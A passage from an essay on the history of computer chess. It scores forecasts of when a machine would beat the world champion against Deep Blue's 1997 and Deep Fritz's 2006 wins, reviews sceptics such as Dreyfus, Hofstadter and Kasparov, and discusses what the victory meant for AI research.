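The best machines had gained roughly 46 rating points a year since the mid-1960s. Newborn's date required progress to become more than twice as fast. He may have based it on his rule that doubling a program's speed added about 100 points. Under that rule, the gap would close in six years if computers doubled in speed every year. Thompson's date required progress to slow to about half its past rate, which fits the report that he thought brute force had hit a "brick wall". The Spracklens' prediction came closest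 to the actual pace.

mclure gave a personal forecast of 25 to 40 years in the same message. All these people knew the same machines and had seen them play, yet their dates ranged from five years away to never. Knowing how strong the programs were in 1981 evidently did not settle how fast they would improve.

### A divided panel and the Edmonton survey

In October 1984, a panel of experts at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) national conference in San Francisco could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. The panel met 13 years before Deep Blue's victory and gave no date that could be checked. Marsland estimated the average rating of the programs at the North American championship, held alongside the conference, at just over 1850, so a sceptic could still point to a very large gap between the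 programs and the best human players.

Five years later, 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 world championship in Edmonton answered the more precise question of what year a chess program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Levy and Newborn published the answers in their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*, and Jay Whitley summarised them in the discussion that Phelps joined. Hsu said 1994, the chess master Larry Kaufman 1995, Hyatt 2000 and Levy 2014. David Cahlander said never. The mean was 2005, excluding those who said never, and Whitley judged the median to be about 2000.

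The median is a better summary than the mean. If the mean leaves out the "never" answers, someone who changed an answer from 2050 to "never" would make the average date earlier. A few very late dates can also pull the mean well away from what most people thought. The median avoids both problems as long as the "never" answers are counted and make up less than half of the total. Whitley did not say how many there were, and seems to have estimated the median by eye.

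Some respondents could also have taken the question to mean a single game, and others a match. Hyatt, who had taken part, wrote in 1993 that he believed it meant a match, since the organisers wanted to know when a computer would become champion. They avoided that wording because FIDE would not have approved such a contest.

The 43 answers were not independent. Levy recalled that programmers at these events talked between rounds and even during the games, so they had heard one another's views. Some may also have chosen 2000 because it is a round number, and it had been the most common answer in Los Angeles too. People who thought the effort hopeless were less likely to travel to Edmonton, although Cahlander's answer shows that at least one sceptic did. The survey is good evidence of what people in computer chess believed in 1989, but it cannot show that such groups generally forecast well,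 because all the answers concerned one event.

The typical predicted date had stayed around 2000 for eight years, although the best machine had improved from barely master level to a US rating of 2550. Machines had closed more than half of the gap in about two-fifths of the time allowed. On past trends, the group should have predicted an earlier date.

Levy's answer of 2014 shows why some people did not simply extend the trend. He had plotted the progress of programs himself in 1986, and extending that trend would have given a much earlier date, but he thought the last step would require something new. A sceptic in the Star Tribune had made a similar argument years before, that someone who can run a mile in four minutes cannot necessarily run it in two. Thompson (1990) wrote in the preface to a book published after the Edmonton event that beating the world champion was already "in sight".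 Levy's chapter in the same book discussed how programs would beat Kasparov, and the editors, Tony Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer, described his proposal as a difficult piece of knowledge engineering.

### Forecasts from 1988 to 1993

The most accurate forecast of the late 1980s, and one of the simplest, came from Hans Berliner's 1988 article on Hitech. He noted that the best machine's rating had risen by about 45 points a year since MacHack VI, and wrote that if this continued, a computer would be world champion by 1998. That date was one year late. Adding 45 points a year to Hitech's 2405 gives about 2855 in 1998, very close to Kasparov's level on the US scale. Berliner warned that it was very difficult to say exactly what a machine would need, and progress did slow after 1988.

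Kasparov badly underestimated chess computers. In January 1988 he said that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, but Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later (Scientific American, 1990).

Deep Thought's success led some people to predict very early dates for a computer world champion. López-Ortiz writes that its developers thought the title was three years away. Hsu had predicted 1994 when asked in Edmonton. A year later he and his colleagues published a date of 1992, but this was the earliest they thought possible, not necessarily the most likely. Leinecker (1990), in *Deep Thought*, quoted Jim Adams of the ACM as predicting a computer champion within four years, even though Kasparov had just beaten Deep Thought 2–0. Marsland and Schaeffer were more careful and wrote only that it might take "a few years".

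By 1993 none of these dates looked likely, and Hyatt had moved his own forecast later. He now expected a machine to win a match between 2010 and 2020, and thought the solution was further away than most people had believed a couple of years earlier. One reason was his program's trouble with passed pawns. He had also seen a program keep a rook on the seventh rank, normally an excellent place for it, when there were no pawns there to attack and the rook was needed elsewhere. Hyatt doubted that Deep Blue would reach its planned 14 plies. Even if it did, he thought a program with such general rules would beat masters but not Kasparov or Karpov, as long as they survived its tactics.

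Hyatt had identified real weaknesses, but he was wrong to think they would take 20 years to fix. He put Kasparov no more than 200 to 300 rating points above the best programs, so his dates implied that machines would gain between 7 and 18 points a year. But the best machine had improved very little since 1988, and someone who worked with a program every day was likely to notice the mistakes it kept making. Hyatt knew far more about chess programs than most forecasters, but his forecast, made only four years before the event, was at least 13 years too late.

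Other contributors to the discussion with Phelps gave separate dates for a computer beating the champion in a single game and in a match. One guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match, and another guessed 1993 and 2003. Paul Rubin also guessed 1996 for a game but said a computer would never win a match, because a champion who had lost one game would have no reason to risk a match against ever stronger machines. The two guesses of 1996 were right. Rubin's reasoning about a match was wrong, since Kasparov agreed to play again after losing a game that year.

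López-Ortiz, also writing in 1993, expected a machine to reach the level of the world's top three players by 1998, beat someone of Kasparov's strength in the following decade and beat the reigning champion by 2022 at the latest. He also quoted a colleague's joke that 40 years of research had only shortened the prediction from "sometime in the next decade" to "in the next three years". The joke fitted the predictions of Deep Thought's developers, but not those of Berliner or most of the people surveyed in Edmonton.

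### How the forecasts scored

In the scores below, "within ten years" counts as a forecast of the tenth year. The two error columns count years from Deep Blue's match win in 1997 and from Deep Fritz's in 2006. Negative numbers mean the forecast was too early.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Predicted year | Error against 1997 | Error against 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | 1967 | −30 | −39 |
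| Levy | 1978 | 1988–98 | −9 to +1 | −18 to −8 |
| Newborn | 1981 | 1986 | −11 | −20 |
| Valvo | 1981 | 1991 | −6 | −15 |
| The Spracklens | 1981 | 1996 | −1 | −10 |
| Most common answer, Los Angeles | 1981 | about 2000 | +3 | −6 |
| Thompson | 1981 | 2006–11 | +9 to +14 | 0 to +5 |
| mclure | 1981 | 2006–21 | +9 to +24 | 0 to +15 |
| Berliner | 1988 | 1998 | +1 | −8 |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | −3 | −12 |
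| Kaufman | 1989 | 1995 | −2 | −11 |
| Hyatt | 1989 | 2000 | +3 | −6 |
| Levy | 1989 | 2014 | +17 | +8 |
| Cahlander | 1989 | never | wrong | wrong |
| Edmonton median | 1989 | about 2000 | +3 | −6 |
| Edmonton mean, without nevers | 1989 | 2005 | +8 | −1 |
| Adams | 1989–90 | 1993–94 | −4 to −3 | −13 to −12 |
| Deep Thought's builders | 1990 | 1992 | −5 | −14 |
| Edwards (bet) | by 1993 | 1995 | −2 | −11 |
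| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–20 | +13 to +23 | +4 to +14 |

The table has 16 dated forecasts by individuals or teams. Measured against 1997, nine were too early, six were too late, and Levy's 1978 range included the right year. Measured against 2006, 12 were too early and two were too late. A critic could therefore make computer chess people look hopelessly optimistic by choosing the later date. The sample is also not random, because Whitley named only five of the 43 people in Edmonton and may have picked them for their variety.

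The later date favors Thompson's forecast most. His range begins in 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's victory but in the same year as Kramnik's defeat. In the foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, Kramnik writes that people had no chance at all by about 2010, which also falls within Thompson's range. Kramnik is convinced that Kasparov was still much stronger than Deep Blue in 1997. While preparing for his own first match with Deep Fritz, he ran Fritz on a laptop through the Deep Blue games and was surprised that it usually chose the same moves or slightly better ones. Levy agreed that Deep Blue had been weaker than Kasparov, but only slightly.

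The length of the match matters too. In 1993 Hyatt had in mind a match of about 20 games, whereas Deep Blue needed to win only a six-game match. If half the games are drawn, a machine rated 100 points below the champion would win a six-game match about 9% of the time, but a 20-game match only about 2%. Someone who had predicted victory in a full-length title match could reasonably say that the 1997 match did not settle the question.

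1997 is still the fairer date for judging most of these forecasts. Simon, Newell, Newborn and Valvo were talking about a machine becoming champion, and Edwards explicitly accepted a match win. In 1990 Thompson described the long-sought goal as defeating the world champion and considered it in sight. He is unlikely to have said that about an event at least 16 years away, so he had probably given up his original date. His estimate of the search depth a champion would need was excellent, but it was partly luck that his date agreed with 2006.

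Levy told Newborn that he had not expected Deep Blue to improve enough between its two matches with Kasparov, because for years he had heard people predict progress faster than it came. By 2005 he remembered his 1986 trend line as having pointed to 1997, although Whitley's summary of his book gives 1994. Discounting other people's dates was sensible after so many misses, but no single correction would have worked for everyone. Doubling the predicted wait would have moved Hsu's date from 1994 to 1999, two years after Deep Blue won, and Thompson's to 2031 or later.

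## Arguments that a machine could not win, and how players reacted

Some people thought a machine would never become chess champion. Their forecasts gave no date to check, but most of these sceptics explained their reasoning, and we can now see where it failed.

### The argument from judgement

People who thought a machine could not win usually argued that strong chess depends on judgement, which nobody could program. Winter's *Chess and Computers* reprints a report of a 1963 discussion on Moscow television about whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, compared chess with music. He argued that a machine could not play chess better than a person, just as a mechanical composer could not rival human imagination. Another grandmaster, Yuri Averbakh, disagreed and expected a machine to be able to compete with grandmasters in about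 35 years. This happened ten years earlier than he predicted.

Kristof (1982), in *Computers near supremacy across the chessboard*, quoted a fuller version of this argument from the grandmaster Edmar Mednis, who doubted that a four-minute miler could run a mile in two. Mednis said that players often decide whether to castle or advance a pawn by intuition about which position is better. That intuition draws on principles such as keeping knights away from the edge of the board, but a program could not apply them as fixed rules because some positions require exceptions.

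The argument runs as follows:

1. Masters win by judgement.
2. Programs lack judgement.
3. Therefore programs cannot beat masters.

Masters do rely mainly on judgement. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before choosing a move, so much of a master's skill must lie in knowing which ones to consider. Programs had very little judgement. *The Pentagon Plays Chess* (Lawson, 1989) quotes Donald Michie, who had bet on the machines in 1968, as saying that Deep Thought "does not have two high-level concepts to rub together". He was exaggerating slightly, because Hsu and colleagues had tuned the 120 or so weights in Deep Thought's evaluation function by comparing its preferences with the moves in 900 master games, so some of its judgement came from people.

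The conclusion still does not follow unless judgement is the only way to win, as some chess writers noticed. After Larsen's defeat, Keene asked whether imagination and intuition might be only inspired guesswork, inadequate against flawless calculation. Winter wrote in 1989 that whether Kasparov's view of computers held up would depend on whether programmers could teach them to judge long-term plans, or whether computers could calculate so well that their inability to plan hardly mattered.

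A 1979 game had already shown, on a small scale, how calculation could replace knowledge. Friedel (2017), in *Computer chess history*, describes how David Levy played Chess 4.8 on German television and reached an ending with his queen against the program's single pawn. Chess players had known for over a century that this kind of ending could be a draw. Chess 4.8 was not programmed with this knowledge and scored itself nine pawns behind. But its search kept finding moves that saved the pawn or would have led to stalemate, and Levy could not win.

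### What Dreyfus said about chess

Accounts of computer chess often say that Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of AI, claimed no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Newsweek repeated the story in May 1997. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, traced it to a sentence in Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), which reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in October 1960.

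Dreyfus also wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." Two years later he lost to MacHack VI, to the delight of AI researchers. As *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) points out, he called himself a rank amateur, so he was not a strong test of a program. The loss showed that programs had improved since 1965, but it contradicted none of his predictions. Even so, the belief that he had ruled out good computer chess altogether spread early. Martin and Williams list *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a 1968 memo by Seymour Papert, among the first sources of that belief.

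Dreyfus's actual argument began with a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that an enemy rook is undefended, then works out how to exploit it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working out "counting out". People examine so few positions that the player could hardly have found the rook by checking every piece and its defenders in turn. Dreyfus also did not believe that the player had been counting out unconsciously at high speed, because the player would then have had no reason to switch to a slow, conscious version of the same process. He concluded that zeroing in was a different kind of thinking, and that digital computers could only count out.

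Selective search was meant to limit the number of moves a program had to examine, but Dreyfus objected that all the known rules for discarding moves either threw away some good ones or risked leaving far too many. Slate and Atkin gave up their own rules in 1973 for much the same reason. Dreyfus had also noted in a footnote that chess and checkers programs without such rules had done at least as well as programs with them.

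He accepted that a checkers program could play well by exploring every line to a limited depth, in some cases as far as 20 moves, but he thought the possibilities in chess multiplied too fast for this to work. That was true of the computers of 1965 but not of Deep Blue.

The day after Kasparov's defeat, Dreyfus said on television that he had always held that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. Martin and Williams found some support for this. In 1965 he had written that a computer can in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, and chess has both. But he had also classed chess as an "uncomputable" game, meaning uncomputable in practice, and said that attempts to program such activities with procedures borrowed from informal human thinking were "doomed to failure". A reader in 1965 could reasonably have concluded that he did not expect a machine champion.

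Martin and Williams think that Dreyfus also overlooked the possibility of a machine that draws directly on records of expert play. Deep Blue stored 700,000 grandmaster games and gave a bonus to moves that had done well in them. But the records could help only in positions that people had reached before, mostly in the opening. More importantly, Dreyfus missed that a search covering only a tiny part of the game could still go deep enough to beat a champion.

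### Hearst, Hofstadter and Kasparov

Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and senior master, wrote in 1976 that a current program could beat a master only if the master made a once-in-a-year blunder, "perhaps in a drunken stupor while playing 50 games simultaneously". *Man and machine* (Hearst, 1977) opened with Simon's failed forecast and a 1975 remark by Earl Hunt that programs were trivial opponents for masters. In 1977 Chess 4.6 beat several masters in blitz games, including Levy and Hans Berliner, and in 1978 Chess 4.7 beat Levy in a game at tournament speed. Hearst's description was out of date within two years, though these results do not strictly refute him because he had written only about the programs of the time.

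Douglas Hofstadter predicted in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. A generally intelligent program might, he thought, but it would be as temperamental as a person and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside the system one is working in, and that a program with this ability would not limit itself to chess.

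Hofstadter accepted that a machine might beat everyone at chess, but denied that a program that could only play chess would do it. He assumed that beating everyone takes real intelligence. By 1979 programs had climbed from beginner to expert level without gaining any ability outside chess, so he needed a reason why the remaining steps would be different. He presented the prediction as a personal opinion that might change, and it later did.

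Kasparov's position changed as machines improved. When asked in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he replied "No way" and offered to advise any grandmaster who had difficulty with computers. Denker and Larsen both lost to machines later that year.

In 1989 a French magazine asked him whether a computer would ever be world champion. "Ridiculous!" he said, and insisted that no machine would ever beat him. He said no program would surpass human intelligence, including intuition and imagination, and asked if the interviewer could picture a machine writing a novel or poetry. This was the argument from judgement again, and it had the same gap, because a machine can win at chess without being able to write a novel.

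By 1990 Kasparov had conceded to Hsu and colleagues that a machine examining a billion positions a second might defeat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He now had a better argument, that the very best players could prepare to exploit a machine's weaknesses. His wins against machines in 1989 and 1996 supported it. The 1997 match was a poor test because he had not been able to study Deep Blue, but Kramnik had a copy of Deep Fritz to prepare with in 2006 and still lost.

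In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov described his surprise when Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in the first game of their 1996 match. He had thought a computer would never make such a move, because it could not understand the long-term effects of changing the pawn structure. A similar move had surprised Levy in 1974. In the Omni interview that Afflictor reprints, he recalled a program in Stockholm that gave up a whole piece for a positional advantage, with no concrete gain in sight.

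### Plans beyond the search horizon

The sceptics were right that programs had serious weaknesses, above all in long-term planning. Winter gives an example from Nottingham in 1936. When Alexander Alekhine resigned against José Raúl Capablanca, Capablanca explained how he would have won. He would have improved the positions of both bishops, a pawn and his king while Black could only wait. Then he would have brought a knight across the board in three moves and given a check that won a rook for the knight. The plan takes at least eight moves by White, or 15 plies, before it wins anything, whereas Belle searched about eight plies.

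Dominic Lawson, a journalist who had not played a tournament game for ten years, tried to exploit this weakness in a telephone game against Deep Thought. Levy advised him to do nothing, but to do it very well. *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, a New Zealand newspaper column from February 1989, recommended the same approach. Lawson played an unusual third move, and Deep Thought answered with two strategic errors in a row. He outplanned the machine and had a winning position by move 32. With a few minutes left, he made several mistakes, and he ran out of time on move 44 in a position that was probably lost. Each player had only half an hour, which favoured the machine.

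Robert Hyatt had a similar problem with isolated passed pawns. In the discussion with Phelps, he wrote that he could usually tell whether such a pawn would survive, but his program could not. A rule against creating them would also have been wrong, because the program had won other games with such pawns. Mednis had made the same point about general principles 11 years earlier.

### How ugly chess won games

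New Scientist published a good reply to the sceptics in December 1982. It agreed that computers played terrible chess, which it called "clumsy, inefficient, diffuse, and just plain ugly". But it argued that human players lost to them because they blundered much more often than they realised. Programs won mainly by finding the miscalculations in their opponents' plans. Searching only a ply or two deeper had helped microcomputers so much because it was enough to expose many common human mistakes.

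Even a low error rate adds up over a game. A player with a 1% chance of a serious oversight on each move has about a 33% chance of making at least one in 40 moves. At 2% per move, the chance rises to about 55%. A program that rarely makes such oversights can therefore win many games without a good plan, provided it survives until its opponent makes one.

Chess players had some evidence that they were fallible. The chess author Fred Reinfeld wrote in 1960 that human chess would always be a struggle full of oversights, with players answering one blunder with another. Winter later found that a cheap chess program on CD-ROM could improve on combinations that annotators had praised. A German magazine had given two exclamation marks to a rook move in the winning attack of a 1928 game, but the program quickly found a forced mate in four that the winner had missed. Smyslov, who had said in 1963 that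 machines could not outplay people, checked one of his best games with a computer in 2004 and found "one mistake after another", and by then he agreed that a computer could outdo anyone.

Hyatt saw the same pattern in 1993. He wrote that programs often beat people from positions full of weaknesses, because their opponents tried to attack all the weaknesses at once, overreached and lost to a tactical blow. He did not expect this to happen to Kasparov. New Scientist's argument explains the defeats of ordinary masters better than those of champions, who make fewer mistakes. But champions still made some, as when Kasparov resigned a drawn position in 1997 and Kramnik overlooked a mate in one move in 2006.

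### Laughter, refusals and proposed bans

Newborn (2020), in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess*, recalls that grandmasters were "in denial" in 1970 and that top players treated the programs as a laughing stock. Some said that good players relied on intuition and that nobody could program it. At the first computer tournament in New York that year, Marsland's program had a bug and played the worst possible eighth and ninth moves in its first game. The audience of computer and chess experts laughed, but in the next round they cheered a short-term sacrifice by the Northwestern program.

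Even mediocre players regarded computer chess as little more than a joke until the late 1970s, according to the introduction to a 1979 magazine article by Levy. By then, stronger players had begun to disagree about it. Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* reported two opposing views from the 1977 world computer championship in Toronto. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, said that people were limited and got tired, while a computer was fast and had a great memory. Edward Lasker, a 92-year-old master, replied, "Some thoughts you can't program." Botvinnik was writing a chess program himself, so he had a stake in the answer. Newborn told the magazine that the best players had come to laugh seven years earlier and were now coming to watch. He predicted that they would come to learn in another seven years.

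As the machines improved, some players avoided them. By 1988, about a third of Hitech's potential opponents were refusing to play it. Ludwig Steinkohl, a German reader, wrote to Winter in 1989 that players in German, Austrian and Swiss tournaments refused to play computers because they wanted to raise their Elo ratings and those games did not count. He asked whether other readers wanted to ban computers from ordinary tournaments and give them separate events. Organisers had already restricted computers in other ways. Deep Thought tied for first with Tony Miles at Long Beach but was ineligible for prize money, so Miles kept the whole $10,000 first prize.

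Other players worried about their livelihoods or used the machines. When Lawson told Nigel Short, then the world's third-ranked player, about Deep Thought, Short said, "My God. Maybe I should start to look for a second career." He was relieved after seeing Lawson's game, but still accused the builders of trying to destroy chess. The grandmaster Kevin Spraggett used Deep Thought to help him prepare for a world championship qualifying match, though Hsu and colleagues saw no effect on the result. Hyatt did not expect machines to ruin the game, and told Kristof that people still held the Kentucky Derby even though they had cars.

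Journalists often presented computer chess as a contest between humans and machines. After Kasparov's two wins in 1989, Compute! (1990) began its report with "Chalk one up for humans." But the same report included Jim Adams's forecast that a computer would be champion within four years.

### "Never" and "not yet"

Many people whom later writers remember as sceptics doubted only how soon a machine would win. In January 1989 Berliner warned Lawson that a successor to Deep Thought would be stronger than Kasparov in about three years. Levy said he would happily bet £100,000 against it, a bet he would have won. In the 1970s he had written that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction, a remark that Afflictor quotes, but in Edmonton in 1989 he predicted one for 2014. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, made a similar judgement but was wrong. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*,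 McDermott (1997) admitted telling students after the 1996 match that computers would need many years to challenge the best players.

| Person | Year | Claim | Doubted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyslov | 1963 | A machine could not play better than a person | The event | Wrong |
| Hofstadter | 1979 | No program that only played chess could beat everyone | The event | Wrong |
| Mednis | 1982 | Computers would never challenge the best players | The event | Wrong |
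| Kasparov | 1989 | No machine would ever beat him | The event | Wrong in 1996 |
| Cahlander | 1989 | No program would ever defeat the champion | The event | Wrong in 1997 |
| Hearst | 1976 | Current programs could beat a master only by a freak blunder | Current ability | Out of date by 1978 |
| Kasparov | 1988 | No grandmaster would lose before 2000 | The date | Wrong within a year |
| Levy | 1989 | No machine champion within three years | The date | Right |
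| McDermott | 1996 | No serious challenge for many years | The date | Wrong within about a year |

Dreyfus is hard to place in either group. He was right to reject Simon's forecast of a computer champion by 1967, and he accepted that a computer could play chess in principle. But in 1965 he gave no sign of expecting the methods then in use to produce a champion.

Strong players disagreed about whether a machine could win. Bobby Fischer, who later became world champion, wrote in a 1968 magazine column that a computer could eventually take the title, since it could not be as hard as putting a man on the moon. He hoped it would not happen in his lifetime, but he lived to see Deep Blue and Deep Fritz win. Some people who knew computers well also said "never". David Cahlander, who gave that answer in Edmonton, had helped develop the Cyber 176 computer and had operated it for Chess 4.8 during Levy's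 television game.

In 1963 the chess writers I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg wrote that people would probably keep the world championship for centuries, unless someone built a "fantastic superspeed electronic brain". Of the arguments that a machine could not win, theirs came closest to identifying speed as the deciding factor.

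## Predictions about what a machine's victory would mean

People on both sides of the argument expected a machine's victory to matter well beyond chess. AI researchers had hoped since the 1950s that a winning program would show how thought works. Kasparov said that a machine able to beat him could also write plays, and that nobody would care about chess any more. These forecasts had no dates, so we can't measure how many years off they were, but we can still check whether most of them came true.

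### What AI was supposed to learn from chess

Herbert Simon said in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor" (quoted in Ensmenger, 2011, *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?*). Shannon, more modestly, thought computer chess had no practical importance but hoped it would open the way to more significant problems, according to the Computer History Museum's *Opening Moves*.

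In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists study Drosophila, the fruit fly, because it is simple and breeds quickly, and because much of what they learn from it applies to other animals. Chess was also simple to describe, and ratings showed whether a program had improved.

By 1991 machines had reached grandmaster level, and a panel at an international AI conference in Sydney asked what AI had gained from computer chess. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) presents the five panelists' views. Jonathan Schaeffer credited chess with showing how far brute force could go, and with search techniques that also worked on other problems. One was iterative deepening, in which a program searches one ply deep, then two, then three, using each result to decide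 which moves to try first at the next depth.

Schaeffer doubted that the results justified the effort. Faster programs won more games, so programmers worked on generating moves 10% faster instead of on programs that could learn. Most of the work, he wrote, was "engineering, not science". David Wilkins thought computer chess had produced a lot for a field with so little funding, but he agreed that fast hardware had made chess less useful for research. He recommended the board game Go, where a program would have to plan and would have more reason to learn. He also wanted a contest in which programs received the rules of a new game only at the start of the match, so that nobody could tune them in advance.

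John McCarthy made Schaeffer's complaint more sharply in *AI as Sport* (1997), a review published a month after Deep Blue's victory. He compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding "racing Drosophila". He wrote that this would have produced some science, but mainly very fast fruit flies.

McCarthy listed three methods that people used and the leading programs did not. People discard most moves without examining them. They quickly reject a move if a similar one has just failed in a similar position. They also divide the board into regions, analyse each separately and then consider how the regions affect one another. Early programs had used the first two methods, but programmers dropped them because computing power could replace them. To show the value of the third, McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought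 people would play it almost as well as the normal game, but existing programs could not search it deeply. He wanted tournaments with strict limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on identical personal computers.

McCarthy was right that a program could play at champion level with far less computation than Deep Blue used. Pocket Fritz did so on a phone 12 years later. But Pocket Fritz came from the competitive, commercial chess programming that he blamed for holding back the science. His complaint that such programs taught researchers little about human thought is harder to rebut.

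His forecast for Go was less accurate. He wrote that a Go program would absolutely have to divide the board into parts, and that nobody knew how to make computers do this well. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo may have learned to do something similar from the games it studied and played, but DeepMind did not have to work out how.

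### What carried over

Chess did give computing some useful tools. In *Mind over Machine*, Hoekenga (2007) interviewed Charles Leiserson, whose group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built \*Socrates, a rival to Deep Blue. The group used chess to test Cilk, a programming language for computers with many processors. The branches of a chess search vary greatly in size, so they are hard to share efficiently among processors. Researchers later used Cilk for linear algebra and biological modelling.

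In his contribution to the 1991 panel, Tony Marsland said that twenty years of championships had shown clearly which methods worked, and he suggested that researchers compare translation and language programs in the same direct way. AI researchers now routinely compare programs on shared benchmarks, though computer chess was not the only model for this practice.

Schaeffer had also predicted that an early defeat of the champion would help re-establish chess as an ideal problem for AI research, but the opposite happened. Leiserson told Hoekenga that sponsors had always been hard to find and became nearly impossible to find after 1997, and his chess team broke up. IBM retired Deep Blue from chess and, according to *Blue funk* (Keene 1997), gave it financial, investment and medical data to analyse.

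Herbert Simon still thought AI researchers could learn from Deep Blue. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997) estimated that it effectively searched four or five branches at each ply. Doubling its speed between the two matches therefore added at most half a ply. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement came from better chess knowledge. They added that people could not keep supplying such knowledge by hand, and that programs would have to learn it.

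Deep Blue learned very little. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that machine-learning methods for games were too primitive at the time to help much. Grandmasters played against the machine to find its weaknesses, which the team then tried to correct.

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017, giving it the rules of chess but no human games and no hand-written evaluation function. It played tens of millions of games against itself and used the results to train a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. The network learned to estimate who stood better and which moves were worth examining. AlphaZero examined only tens of thousands of positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million, yet it beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest engines. Shannon had recommended this kind of selective search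 in 1950, but AlphaZero learned its own criteria for selecting moves.

The same method mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi. That came close to the contest Wilkins had proposed, although AlphaZero needed a huge number of practice games to learn each new game, not just the rules. Learning from self-play was not new to chess. Robert Levinson told the 1991 panel about Morph, a program that learned patterns from its own games and looked only one ply ahead. It was not even programmed with the knowledge that having more pieces is good. Campbell recalled that hardware of the period could not support large networks, which helps to explain why such programs did not win championships.

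The hope that chess would contribute to more general AI was partly justified, but Deep Blue's victory over the world champion turned out to be poor evidence of such a contribution. The methods that later spread to other problems depended on learning, which Deep Blue hardly used.

### Whether a champion must be able to think

After beating Deep Thought in 1989, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also "write the best plays" and know everything about history, literature and people. "That's impossible," he added, according to Hoekenga. Kasparov made much the same argument to a French magazine that year.

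In an essay for the journal Daedalus, Bolter (1984) treated playing chess and understanding language as separate abilities. He wrote that a breakthrough in computer chess would put only a very small number of masters out of work, and that it would be a long time before a home computer could reliably summarise the New York Times. When Deep Blue won, it could not read a book. Computers that could write a passable play arrived more than 20 years later, with language models, which did not grow out of chess programs.

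In his 1979 book, Douglas Hofstadter treated chess as a creative activity comparable to music or literature, and expected any program that could beat everyone to be generally intelligent. By February 1996, when Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, a decade of progress by chess computers had changed his mind. A New York Times report, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, quotes him: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as a plane flies without flapping its wings.

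Others disagreed about the same games. Simon told the newspaper that Deep Blue did think, because it combined its enormous search with some ability to select. The philosopher John Searle compared the machine to a pocket calculator and said that human intelligence required consciousness. Drew McDermott wrote after the 1997 match that Deep Blue was not actually intelligent, but he found the usual argument for this conclusion "quite faulty". That argument was that Deep Blue relied on brute force and did not choose moves as a person does.

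Shannon had predicted this disagreement in 1950, when he wrote that a successful chess machine would force people either to admit that thinking could be mechanized or to narrow their concept of thinking. Simon accepted that thinking could be mechanized, while Hofstadter narrowed his concept of it.

Hofstadter's change of mind could mean that he had learned something about chess. Among people, strong chess seems to go with other intellectual abilities, so they naturally treated it as a sign of intelligence. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play strong chess without having those other abilities. Lanier, in *Why the Deep Blues?*, suggests that many people misjudged the game because they are bad at it and so find it fascinating. Understanding a sentence seems ordinary to them because everyone can do it, even though it looks much harder to a computer scientist. Some people had doubted the link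 between chess and intelligence earlier. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls finding Hofstadter's prediction far-fetched even in 1979, but acknowledges that hindsight may have affected this memory.

A less generous explanation is that people changed the standard for intelligence so that only humans would meet it. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked in 1996 what "the new arbitrary measure" would be now that a machine had won a game, and suggested Go or filling in a tax form. AI researchers had seen this reaction before. Henry Lieberman of the MIT Media Lab told Hoekenga that people stop counting a success as AI once they understand how it works. Reading printed text, for example, was once a hard AI problem but became an ordinary feature of desktop scanners. Some critics even objected that Deep Blue could not move its own pieces, though this was irrelevant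 to whether it could think.

It helps to distinguish these explanations by asking whether a machine could ever meet a person's new standard. Hofstadter named a test that a machine might pass when he said he would feel it was a terrible thing if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level. He had also openly admitted his mistake. Learning is therefore the better explanation in his case, but he learned too narrow a lesson. He had assumed that chess required a mind because people used their minds to play it, and he then made the same assumption about music and literature. Searle did not change his standard, because no chess result could have shown that a machine was conscious.

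Kasparov's opinion changed more than once. In 1996 he wrote in Time that one of Deep Blue's moves had given him his "first glimpse of artificial intelligence". By 2010 he called the machine only as intelligent as a programmable alarm clock. In MIT Technology Review's *I Was There When* (2022), he said the first game he lost in 1996 had already shown that chess was not as special as everyone had thought, although he had not seen it that way at the time.

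### Chess after Deep Blue

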